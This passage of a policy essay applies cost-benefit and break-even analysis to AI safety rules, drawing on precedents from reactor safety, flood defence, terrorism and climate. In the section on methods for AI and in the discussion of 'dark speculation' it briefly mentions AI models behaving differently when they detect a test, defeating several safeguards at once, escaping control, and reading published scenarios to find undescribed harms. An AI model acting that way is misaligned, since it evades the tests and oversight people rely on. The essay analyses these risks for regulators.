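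If rules continue by default, a bad one may last for decades. A review deadline that courts can enforce would help, since lawsuits did eventually make the EPA review its air standards. The legislature could also require itself to vote on the reviewers' recommendations within a few months, so that it couldn't ignore them without a recorded vote.

Triggers need a default too, because the tests will often be inconclusive. A law could require safeguards once a developer can no longer show that a dangerous capability is absent, which is roughly what Anthropic did in 2025. That default is reasonable for filters and better security but harder to justify for a long pause, because a false alarm would be very expensive. A legislature might therefore require stronger evidence for a pause.

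The developer should not be the only one to decide what the evidence means. All five programmes that McCray and colleagues identified separated the people who assessed the evidence from those who changed the rule. For AI, an independent body could run the tests and publish the results, and the regulator would then have to respond.

A national law would still leave foreign competitors free to continue. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. If that estimate is right, the United States could pause all its developers for a few months and probably keep its lead. A longer pause would create the same problem between countries that led Anthropic to drop its pledge.

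## How regulators have priced catastrophes without accident records

A break-even test, a risk ranking and an expiring rule work better with some estimate of how likely a disaster is and how much damage it would do. Governments have made such estimates for disasters that had never happened or had happened too rarely for anyone to calculate a rate, including reactor meltdowns, extreme floods, terrorist attacks, laboratory leaks and a much hotter climate. Some of these estimates have held up far better than others, mostly because the analysts had better evidence.

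### Reactor meltdowns

Early reactor engineers worked without estimates of how likely accidents were. As the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* explains, they chose a set of accidents that a plant had to survive, designed the plant conservatively and relied on several layers of protection. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate how likely a major accident was, although none had happened at a commercial plant.

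Rasmussen broke the unprecedented accident into smaller failures that had happened before. An event tree starts with one fault, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. Engineers estimate the chance of each failure with a fault tree, which traces the failure back to pumps, valves and switches. According to Nuclear News (2021), Rasmussen could draw on a growing body of operating data. For example, if a pipe bursts on average once in 1,000 years of operation, and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, the core will melt this way on average once in 100,000 years.

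The *Reactor Safety Study*, which the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued in 1975, put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, give or take a factor of five. Its executive summary suggested that, with 100 reactors running, a reactor accident that killed 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteorite strike that killed as many.

Multiplying probabilities along a branch is valid only if the failures are independent or the analyst knows how they are linked. Two backup pumps that each fail one time in 100 will fail together one time in 10,000 if their faults are unrelated, but one time in 100 if every fault disables both. When Rasmussen's team did not know how closely failures were linked, they sometimes took the geometric mean of the two extremes (1 in 1,000 for these pumps), which was little more than a guess.

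In 1977 the NRC appointed an outside panel under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues praised the method but thought Rasmussen's study had greatly understated its uncertainty. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short official history, also says that the study's summary gave very low probabilities too confidently. The NRC told its staff to use the method cautiously. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later, and the study's reputation recovered because Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important causes of meltdowns.

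Industry reviewers criticized the numbers less harshly. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article named after the study's report number, cites a review by the electricity industry's research institute, which found that the error ranges were perhaps too narrow but not necessarily by much. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's estimate of average risk was probably 12 times too high and its error ranges 13 times too narrow. Both could be true, because an estimate can overstate the risk and also understate its own uncertainty.

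By the end of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 years in total, and five had melted down. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the expected number was less than one, and even at 1 in 4,000, the pessimistic end of the range, it was less than four. The comparison is rough, because the study covered two American plants and Chernobyl was a very different design. But three of the five meltdowns happened within days of each other after one tsunami, and the study handled this kind of linked failure worst.

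### Safety goals and filtered vents

In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals that limited risk instead of putting a money value on lives. A plant should raise a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident, or of cancer, by no more than 0.1% of its existing level. Americans then had about a 5-in-10,000 yearly chance of accidental death, so the limit for accidents was 5 in 10 million a year. Engineers still needed Rasmussen's kind of calculation to show that a plant met the limits. Because the goals concern the health of individuals, a plant could meet them easily if everyone nearby would be evacuated in time, and still be capable of making a whole district uninhabitable.

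This gap mattered after Fukushima, where most of the damage was of that kind. In November 2012 the NRC's staff recommended filtered vents for American reactors with containment buildings similar to Fukushima's, so that operators could relieve pressure in an accident without releasing most of the radioactive material. Common Dreams' *Nuclear Regulator Majority Vote Disregards Agency Staff Safety Recommendation* (2013) counts 31 such reactors. According to Power Magazine, the NRC thought a filter could cost up to $15 million, while other estimates reached $30 million or more.

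The staff admitted that the benefits they could quantify did not cover the cost. They recommended the filters anyway, partly because a containment building is the last barrier between a melted core and the public. Whether a filter repays its cost depends heavily on the accident rate. If a reactor has 20 years left and a 1-in-50,000 yearly chance of a severe accident, a $15 million filter has to prevent $37.5 billion of damage in that accident to repay its cost, but only $3.75 billion if the yearly chance is 1 in 5,000.

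In March 2013 the commissioners rejected the filters and required only vents that would still work in a severe accident (NRC 2013). Only the chairwoman, Allison Macfarlane, supported the staff. Beyond Nuclear (2014), an anti-nuclear group, accused the commission of shielding the industry. The staff's *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction*, by Satorius, examined filtering again, and the commission ended the work in 2015. Its decision was reasonable if the purpose was to meet the safety goals, but those goals leave out most of what Fukushima cost. No American reactor has since had an accident that would show whether the filters were worth buying.

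### Dike heights after the 1953 flood

On 1 February 1953 the sea broke through Dutch dikes in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. Dutch engineers had traditionally built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record, and this one was far higher. The government appointed a Delta Commission, which asked the mathematician David van Dantzig how high the dikes should be. Reliable tide records went back only to 1888, but he needed to estimate the heights of floods that might come once in many thousands of years.

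*Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (van Dantzig, 1956) started from an engineer's finding that the yearly chance of a high tide reaching a given level at the Hook of Holland halved with every extra 21 centimetres of height. The worst floods were somewhat higher than this pattern predicted, so van Dantzig's colleagues separately analysed the storms that followed the most dangerous path, which raised the figure to 25 centimetres. Van Dantzig then assumed that the pattern continued for floods nobody had seen, but admitted that there were no grounds for expecting it to hold in the long run.

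A higher dike costs more to build but reduces the expected damage. The total cost is lowest when the last centimetre costs exactly as much as the damage it prevents, which gives this formula:

**X = (1/α) × ln(100 × p₀ × V × α / (δ × k))**

X is the number of metres to add to the dike, and p₀ is the yearly chance that the sea will overtop it at its present height. V is the loss if that happens, α measures how quickly that chance falls as the dike is raised, k is the cost of each extra metre, and δ is the interest rate in per cent.

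Van Dantzig did not trust his estimates of these quantities, so he looked for a height that would be safe under the worst realistic values. He set p₀ at 0.0038, α at 2.6, k at 42 million guilders, and δ at 2 after subtracting economic growth. He valued the property at 10 billion guilders and doubled that to allow for deaths and disruption. With these values, the formula adds about 2.1 metres to a 4.25-metre dike. A fuller version, which allows for the slow sinking of the land, gave a total height of 6.73 metres. He thought combining all the worst values was too pessimistic, and judged that about 6 metres would be safe enough.

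Even large errors in most of the doubtful numbers change the result little, because those numbers are inside a logarithm. A tenfold error in the estimated loss changes the best height by only 0.9 metres. The result is more sensitive to α, the rate at which the chance of a flood falls as the dike gets higher. If that chance falls about a quarter more slowly than he assumed, the dike needs another half metre.

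Van Dantzig left two gaps that matter for larger catastrophes. He said that no mathematical or economic argument could determine the factor for human lives, so the responsible authorities had to choose it. He also recognised that a large enough flood might leave the country without the resources to recover, or even to survive as a nation. The loss would then jump, but he left this jump out of the formula because he could estimate neither its size nor its probability.

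*Economically Efficient Flood Protection Standards for the Netherlands* reports that Dutch law later required protection against floods expected once in 1,250 years along the upper rivers and once in 10,000 years around Amsterdam and Rotterdam. On van Dantzig's curve, the once-in-10,000-years level at the Hook of Holland is about 5 metres. The government therefore accepted less protection than he had recommended, although engineers build dikes with some margin.

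In *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, Eijgenraam (2006) called van Dantzig's solution "both incomplete and wrong", mainly because it sets the same chance of a flood after every improvement. That chance ought to fall as a country grows richer, because the same flood destroys more. Later economists have improved the model but kept its basic comparison of costs and losses. The sea dikes have held since 1953, but that proves little, because dikes that failed once a century on average would have about an even chance of lasting 70 years.

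### Terrorist attacks

Terrorists, unlike storms, can study airport security and attack somewhere else, so past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. The United States also had very few large attacks to estimate their frequency from. As its security rules multiplied after September 2001, the Office of Management and Budget asked for public comments on how to analyse them, and responded in its report on federal regulation (OMB 2003). Break-even analysis became the usual method for analysing such rules.

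The best worked example is a rule requiring travellers to show a passport or similar document at American land borders. In 2008, Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette of RAND estimated the expected yearly loss from terrorism using an insurance industry model that relied heavily on expert judgement about what terrorists would do. The estimate ranged from $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion, depending on the value given to deaths and injuries. To repay its cost of roughly $350 million a year, the rule had to reduce the risk by 7% at the higher estimate or 13% at the lower. If the true risk was half as large, the required percentage reduction would double. The government put the rule into effect in 2009, and nobody can say whether it has reduced the risk by 7%.

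Break-even analysis can also show clearly that a measure isn't worth its cost. Mark Stewart and John Mueller calculated in 2011 that full-body scanners at American airports would pay for themselves only if terrorists would otherwise attack a plane from those airports more than once every two years. The Transportation Security Administration kept the scanners, although attacks had been much rarer than that, even allowing for those that existing security had prevented.

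The share of risk that a measure removes is easier to investigate than the chance of an attack, because a government can test the measure without waiting for a real attack. In 2015 the press reported that undercover testers had carried banned items through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The tests covered the whole checkpoint, not just the scanners, but an analyst who had assumed that screening stopped most attackers would have had to reconsider.

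### Laboratory pandemics

After several accidents in government laboratories, the US government paused funding in October 2014 for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Scientists disagreed about the danger. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in a laboratory carried between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic that could kill millions. Ron Fouchier, whose own laboratory had made a bird flu virus spread between ferrets, calculated that the work would cause an outbreak about once every 33 billion years. He multiplied the protection he expected from each safeguard, so his figure depended on the safeguards failing independently.

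The National Institutes of Health hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, which published its risk and benefit assessment in 2016. Its analysts modelled an accident step by step, from a spill or torn glove to an infected worker and then to an outbreak. Laboratories had published few records of their own mistakes, so the analysts borrowed rates of human error from other industries. They did not trust the result enough to base their conclusions on an absolute probability, so they mainly compared the modified viruses with natural ones and asked which changes would add most to the risk. They described the benefits without assigning them monetary values.

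Comparing the risks was sensible because an error in the rate of torn gloves affects both sides equally. The comparison let the government's advisers single out a small group of experiments for extra review, and funding resumed under that system in December 2017. But comparing two viruses cannot show whether the riskier experiment is worth doing. After COVID-19, critics complained that the government had sent only a handful of projects for review, and in 2023 its advisory board recommended widening the system. A presidential order in May 2025 stopped funding for dangerous gain-of-function work until a stricter policy was ready, although the government still had no better estimate of the probability.

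### Fat tails and the price of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the estimated damage, in money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2010, a US government group calculated it by running three economic models thousands of times with different assumptions about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. A few runs produced extreme warming, and these raised the average. The group published a central figure of $21 a tonne, along with the 95th-percentile result of $65 to show what a bad outcome would cost. By 2023, the EPA had raised the central figure to $190, partly by giving more weight to future harm.

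The economist Martin Weitzman thought averages of this kind could badly mislead. In a 2009 article, he argued that climate damage has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of an outcome falls slowly as the outcome gets worse. The following invented example shows why this matters. Each loss is ten times as large as the one before, and its yearly probability is a hundred times smaller in one case but only five times smaller in the other.

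| Loss | Chance falling quickly | Expected loss | Chance falling slowly | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 in 10 | $1 billion | 1 in 10 | $1 billion |
| $100 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | 1 in 50 | $2 billion |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | 1 in 250 | $4 billion |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 10 million | $1 million | 1 in 1,250 | $8 billion |

If the chance falls quickly, the analyst can ignore the worst cases, because they add almost nothing to the total of about $1.1 billion. If it falls slowly, the last row contributes more than all the others together, and the total depends mostly on where the analyst stops adding rows. Another row, for a loss of $100 trillion, would roughly double the total from $15 billion to $31 billion.

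Weitzman showed with his "dismal theorem" that such a tail can arise from ignorance alone. With only a few observations, we don't know how widely outcomes vary, and that uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely than a bell curve would suggest. He also assumed, as is standard in economics, that each further loss hurts more as people approach having nothing. The expected harm then has no upper limit, and society should apparently give up almost everything to prevent it. Weitzman did not recommend that. He concluded that somebody has to cap the possible loss used in the analysis, and that the choice of cap can matter more to the result than anything else.

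William Nordhaus, who built one of the three models, replied in 2011 that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and society would pay without limit to avoid even the smallest chance of ruin. People don't behave that way, as their modest spending on watching for asteroids shows. Nordhaus also argued that governments could learn during the century and cut emissions faster if warming was worse than expected, so a catastrophe would require a failure of policy as well as bad luck.

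Nordhaus is right that the infinite result comes from the assumptions and shouldn't guide policy. But his defence doesn't show that the ordinary calculation is reliable, because a finite answer can still depend on the cap. He and Weitzman also disagreed about damage that nobody had observed. In Nordhaus's model, 6°C of warming reduced world output by about a tenth, while Weitzman thought a loss of half was plausible. The argument about learning is persuasive if people can see the danger coming and have time to respond, but it is weaker for a sudden catastrophe.

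Weitzman listed asteroids, pandemics and "runaway computer systems" among the few dangers that might be as bad as extreme climate change, but thought there was a better scientific basis for estimating the probability of extreme climate change. Research has since strengthened that basis. In 2021 the UN's climate panel judged it very likely that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by between 2°C and 5°C, a narrower range than before. Scientists lowered the estimated probability of extreme warming by combining physics, temperature records and evidence about ancient climates.

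### Circular A-4 on what agencies cannot quantify

OMB's Circular A-4 contains the official American advice on these problems. In the 2003 edition, OMB told agencies to do a formal probability analysis for any rule with an economic impact above $1 billion, and warned that it might return rules whose analysis fell short. Where data are missing, Circular A-4 suggests consulting experts in a structured way. If agencies cannot quantify an important benefit, they can calculate how large it would have to be for the rule to break even, but Circular A-4 does not treat that result as decisive.

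It also tells agencies to consider postponing a rule until they have better data, and to weigh the cost of delay. This is good advice for regulating a pesticide, but it can be dangerous when a disaster would come without warning.

OMB published a draft revision in April 2023 (Robinson, *Guidance Is Not Enough*) and put it through public comment, external peer review and review by other agencies before issuing the final version that November (OMB 2023). The most important change for distant catastrophes was to the discount rate, which determines how much a future loss counts today. The 2003 edition normally uses 3% and 7% a year, while the 2023 edition used 2%. A $1 trillion loss in 50 years counts as about $34 billion today at 7%, $228 billion at 3% and $372 billion at 2%. The 2023 edition also let agencies account for people's dislike of risk, so that preventing a rare disaster could be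 worth more than the average loss it avoids.

The return to the 2003 text of Circular A-4 followed an executive order of 31 January 2025, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025). In April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) also restored the 1992 version of a companion circular on federal programmes. OMB's list of memoranda showed no later replacement for Circular A-4 as of July 2026, so agencies still work from the 2003 text.

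The same executive order also requires an agency that proposes a new rule to identify at least ten old ones to repeal, and the savings must offset the new rule's cost. The new rule's benefits do not count towards this offset, however large or certain they are. Rules on national or homeland security are exempt, so officials who wanted a costly precaution against catastrophe would have a reason to describe it as a security measure.

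In some recent decisions, officials have treated uncertainty as a reason to set no price at all. OMB guidance of May 2025 told agencies to stop pricing greenhouse gas emissions except where the law requires it. In January 2026 the EPA stopped assigning a dollar value to some health benefits of cleaner air because the old figures had conveyed too much certainty, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). The article notes that Congress told the EPA to set many air standards without weighing costs against health benefits, so the change need not weaken those standards. But when an analysis adds up dollars, a benefit without a price is easily treated as zero. The EPA could have published a wide range of values instead.

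The Department of Transportation has given itself more discretion. A rule it issued in April 2026 requires officials either to provide a cost-benefit analysis or to explain why the expected impact or safety need makes one unnecessary, according to the National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026). Officials may also issue a rule whose costs exceed its measured benefits if they give reasons. The NRC's staff made this kind of argument for filtered vents, which the commissioners were free to reject.

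### Which methods could work for AI

Rasmussen had records of individual pumps and valves, van Dantzig had 65 years of tides, and climate scientists have physics. Analysts of AI have only partial substitutes:

| Method | Source of the estimate | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Event and fault trees | Failure records for parts | Tests of individual safeguards |
| Extending a flood curve | Decades of tide measurements | Reports of small incidents |
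| Climate simulation | Physics and past climates | No accepted model of how control is lost |
| Comparing modified and natural viruses | A shared model of accidents | Tests of two AI systems or safeguards |
| Break-even analysis | Estimates of cost, loss and effectiveness | The same estimates, with effectiveness partly testable |

The flood method is the least suitable for AI. Small and large floods are both high water, so it was reasonable to put them on one curve. Nobody has shown that chatbot errors and a loss of human control belong on the same curve, so counting the errors may be no help in estimating the risk of the catastrophe. The climate method also fails, at least for now, because it depends on an accepted model of how the harm arises, which AI risk still lacks.

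Event trees are more promising, though mainly for organising the problem. Analysts could list the steps an AI system might take to escape control and test the safeguard at each one. But unlike valves, some AI models have behaved differently when they appeared to detect a test. A capable system might also defeat several safeguards in the same way, so multiplying their failure rates could repeat Fouchier's mistake on a larger scale. Testers should attack the safeguards together as well as separately. Even then, they would learn how well the safeguards work, but not how often a system will try to get past them.

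Comparison and break-even analysis don't require accident records, and regulators could use both for AI now. A comparison can identify the safer of two models or the better of two safeguards, even if nobody knows the absolute risk of either. Break-even analysis can work with rough limits on the loss and the rule's effectiveness. Neither method gives the probability of a catastrophe, so officials must still judge whether it is above the break-even point. The dispute over filtered vents shows that officials may reject their own experts' judgement when the measured benefits fall short.

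## What a cost-benefit test says about an AI safety rule

Suppose an AI safety rule makes developers test their most powerful models and protect them from theft. The rule costs $5 billion a year and cuts the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people by a tenth. At $13 million per statistical life, the deaths would amount to a loss of $130 trillion. By the break-even formula, the rule repays its cost if the catastrophe would otherwise have at least a 1-in-2,600 chance each year.

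The same rule looks much worse as protection against a cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage. Removing a tenth of that risk is worth $5 billion a year only if the attack has at least a 50% chance of happening each year. A pause in AI development that cost $1 trillion a year and halved the risk of the 10-million-death catastrophe would be worth it only if the catastrophe had at least about a 1.5% chance of happening each year.

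### Official values and uncertain costs

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated, values a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025. Using this figure instead of $13 million changes the results very little. The choice of whose deaths to count changes them much more. Circular A-4 directs agencies to focus on costs and benefits to people in the United States, who make up about 4% of the world's population. If the catastrophe killed the same share of people in every country, about 415,000 of the 10 million dead would be American.

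| Policy and harm | Yearly chance needed at $13 million a life | At $14.2 million | At $14.2 million, American deaths only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion rule, 10 million deaths | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 120 |
| $5 billion rule, $100 billion cyberattack on the US | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| $1 trillion pause, 10 million deaths | 1 in 65 | 1 in 71 | 1 in 3 |

An agency that follows the circular could therefore reject a rule that would easily pass if the agency counted the effects on everyone, including foreigners. Other governments would have the same incentive to leave foreigners out, and each might reject a precaution whose benefits to all of them together would exceed its cost.

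The costs in the table are still guesses. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that bringing a typical high-risk AI system worth €170,000 into line with its proposed AI Act would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking. At those prices, a government would have to regulate hundreds of thousands of systems to reach $5 billion. But the estimate concerns ordinary products such as hiring software, and it leaves out what people lose when a useful system arrives late. For a rule on the most powerful models, the losses from delay could easily exceed the cost of compliance. The required probability rises in proportion to the cost, so if the rule costs $50 billion rather than $5 billion, every required probability in the table should be ten times higher. For the cyberattack it would exceed 100%, so preventing that attack could not justify the rule on its own, however likely the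 attack was.

### Jones's spending model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones uses the size of the danger to work out how much a country should spend on reducing it. He compares AI with COVID-19, a pandemic with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, during which Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity. If advanced AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone over the next decade or two, each person faces a larger risk than they did from COVID-19. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

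Being willing to pay that much doesn't mean that the money would achieve anything. Jones therefore adds a formula for how spending reduces the risk, which can be written as follows:

**remaining risk = initial risk × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^G]**

G is the total spent, measured in years of GDP. φ is the share of the risk that spending could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that spending one year of GDP would remove. In the main case, the initial risk is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and the danger comes once, after ten years. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, or 1.58 years of GDP in total, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

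Jones places no value on future generations in this calculation. Valuing one future generation as large as the present one raises the figure to 29.5% of GDP. The figure falls to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%.

Nobody knows φ or ξ, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but that average is a poor guide to policy because in 33% of the runs the best choice was to spend nothing. In 65% of the runs it was to spend at least 1% of GDP.

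Spending stops being worthwhile when the danger is small or the money does little good. Under the main case's other assumptions, the risk over the decade has to be above roughly 0.3% for any spending to be worthwhile. Jones drew the initial risk evenly from 0% to 2%, so only one run in twenty had a risk below 0.1%. Someone who thinks the true figure is probably one in a million would reject that distribution, and therefore the 8.1% based on it.

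The value of ξ is even harder to defend, because no country has spent a large share of its income on AI safety and measured the result. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said he couldn't give the exact number. His result is best taken as an argument that large spending could be reasonable, and it offers little help in judging any particular rule.

The model also takes the development of AI as given. In an earlier paper, Jones asked how much risk people should accept in return for much faster growth, and found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also made people live longer. *The AI Dilemma*, an online extension of that paper's model, adds the option of a pause and allows for growth from other sources. A country has less reason to accept a high risk the more it would grow without advanced AI. The cost of the $1 trillion pause also depends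 on how well the economy would do in the meantime.

### Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply standard American cost-benefit methods to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. The package includes vaccine prototypes, a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years.

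A global catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The risk figures come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) from AI over a century, and a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics. Combining these with Ord's 5% for full-scale nuclear war gives about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in a global catastrophe within ten years, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

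Shulman and Thornley assume that the package lowers the ten-year risk by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the lowest official figure for 2021, and assume that all the costs come immediately and all the benefits after ten years. At a discount rate of 7% a year, the benefits are worth $646 billion, well above the cost. They think a 0.5-point reduction is more likely. With that reduction, a life valued at $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

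Most of these choices are cautious, but the 0.1 points are a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend them by asking the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000. Even on their lowest valuation, the package would break even if it prevented a catastrophe in about one world in 1,600. They allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and that part alone would break even at only about one world in 65,000. This is a strong case for funding research, but it doesn't transfer directly to a licence or a pause, because those can keep useful products off the market and research doesn't.

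### Forecasts on both sides of the line

A 2022 forecasting tournament brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the medians were 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI by 2030, they were 0.02% and 0.0001%.

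The next table compares these estimates with two higher ones. If AI killed all 340 million Americans, the loss at $14.2 million each would be about $4,800 trillion. The $5 billion rule would then pass the test if the yearly chance of this catastrophe were at least 1 in 97,000, and the $1 trillion pause would pass if it were at least 1 in 2,400. The yearly figures spread each forecast evenly over its period.

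| Source of the estimate | Chance of extinction from AI | Rough yearly chance | $5 billion rule | $1 trillion pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, to 2030 | 0.0001% | 1 in 8 million | Fails | Fails |
| AI specialists, to 2030 | 0.02% | 1 in 40,000 | Passes | Fails |
| Superforecasters, to 2100 | 0.38% | 1 in 21,000 | Passes | Fails |
| AI specialists, to 2100 | 3% | 1 in 2,600 | Passes | Just fails |
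| AI researchers' median, next 100 years | 5% | 1 in 1,900 | Passes | Passes |
| Ord, next 100 years | 10% | 1 in 950 | Passes | Passes |

The estimates therefore fall on both sides of each line. The rule does well only because of the table's assumption that it removes a tenth of the risk. If it removed a thousandth, the yearly chance of catastrophe would have to be at least 1 in 970 to justify it, and only Ord's estimate would be high enough, barely. The two highest estimates also include outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, so counting those outcomes as if everyone died overstates the loss somewhat.

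Every row may be unreliable. The tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT, and only about 30 AI specialists answered the questions on AI. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a year or two, and that skill may not help much with forecasts for 2100. The researchers' median comes from a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. About 20,000 researchers were invited and fewer than 3,000 took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scientific association, declined because he thought many of the questions were written from the point of view of people who already feared extinction. If others stayed away for the same reason, the median is too high.

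Forecasts of smaller disasters are newer and agree much more closely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts and superforecasters in May and June 2026 for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, or between 4% and 5% a year. In 2022, by contrast, superforecasters were far less worried than experts about extinction.

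Even a 5% annual probability is only a tenth of what the $5 billion rule needs to break even against the $100 billion cyberattack. The true shortfall is probably greater, because the forecast also counts much smaller disasters. An accident that killed 50 people would qualify, though its cost would be well under $1 billion using official values of a life. At 5%, a rule aimed only at $100 billion cyberattacks should cost no more than about $500 million a year.

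Some surveys measure tolerance for risk instead of its probability. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) found that most of the national security experts it questioned put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey. Officials could learn something about these experts' values from the result, but they can't compare it with a break-even probability.

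### Dark speculation

Forecasters can estimate the risk of only those disasters that somebody asks them about. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to identify more of them. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has thought of yet. It proposes writing detailed stories to move events from the third group to the second, then having insurance underwriters quantify the risks.

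The idea comes from terrorism insurance. The US Treasury sends insurers a description of an attack that has never happened and asks what it would cost them. In one exercise, a car bomb in Atlanta spreads radioactive caesium over about 10 kilometres. The description gives the street corner, the weight of the explosive and the direction of the wind. An insurer can then look up which of its customers are in the affected area and add up the claims for property, lost business and injured workers.

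For AI, one team would write a story with a clear chain of causes. In an example from the paper, a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. A separate group of underwriters would estimate how often to expect such an event and how much it would cost. An agency would multiply the two numbers and add the result to the expected losses from known harms. It would then publish the story with its estimate and commission another story, stopping when a further round would probably cost more than it was worth. The stories would also show where someone could have interrupted the chain, for example by watching for suspicious requests to the model.

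Carpenter and colleagues calculate what an analyst misses by leaving this out:

**missed yearly loss = (1 − π) × λ × ξ**

Here λ is the yearly frequency of the imagined event, ξ is now its average cost, and π is the chance that the analyst would have thought of it anyway. An event with a yearly frequency of 1 in 1,000 and a cost of $500 billion has an expected cost of $500 million a year. An analyst with a 20% chance of thinking of it unaided would miss $400 million of that on average.

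Nobody knows the true risk, so the formula measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate. It therefore shows that speculation helps only if the underwriters are about right. If they put the frequency at ten times its real value, an analyst who ignored the story would be closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that frightened writers and frightened underwriters could together set off an unjustified ban. They want to keep the two groups separate so that the underwriters can judge a terrifying story to be practically impossible.

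This separation is the best part of the proposal, though it may not be enough. A good disaster story is vivid by design, and it could sway underwriters as the description of cancer swayed Zeckhauser and Sunstein's law students. Underwriters who set real premiums lose business or money when they misjudge a risk, but these underwriters would not, because nobody would be buying a policy. The Atlanta exercise is also only a partial precedent, because the Treasury asked for the losses but not the probability.

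The paper lists other weaknesses. Writers may keep returning to disasters that resemble famous ones. The model treats attacks as independent, but they may come in clusters. An AI system trying to cause harm could read the published stories and choose a method they don't describe, so an agency might have to keep some of them secret. The method also leaves out any disaster that nobody has imagined by the end of the last round. It would still be cheap to try, and Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether it is useless is to run it.

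Insurers may struggle to provide better numbers. Even in cyber insurance, a much older business, a review that the paper cites found few studies of how large the losses are, and the models relied heavily on past claims. Insurers are now excluding AI damage from many policies, so they will have fewer claims to learn from.

### Rigging the test

A supporter of strict rules can make any rule pass a break-even test by assuming an infinite loss, which stays infinite when multiplied by any probability above zero. A very large finite loss has nearly the same effect. If an analyst adds a trillion future people to the death toll at $14.2 million each, the $5 billion rule passes at a yearly chance of about 1 in 280 million, far below even the most sceptical forecast in the table. Carpenter and colleagues warn in a footnote against assigning an infinite or massive loss to one imagined event, because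 it could then outweigh every benefit of AI.

Shulman and Thornley care a great deal about future generations, yet they advise against including them in a government's calculation in this way. It would require the government to impose extreme sacrifices on people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. Someone who thinks AI might prevent extinction can also use the same method to oppose every rule, by entering an infinite benefit for AI.

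An opponent of regulation can defeat a rule by counting an unknown harm as zero. Suppose an agency truthfully says it can't estimate the probability of losing control of an AI system. It lists the benefit of preventing that as "not quantified" and counts only the benefit of preventing cyberattacks, worth at most $500 million a year. The summary shows benefits of at most a tenth of the rule's $5 billion cost. Each entry is defensible, but the total is misleading, as it was for the filtered vents on American reactors.

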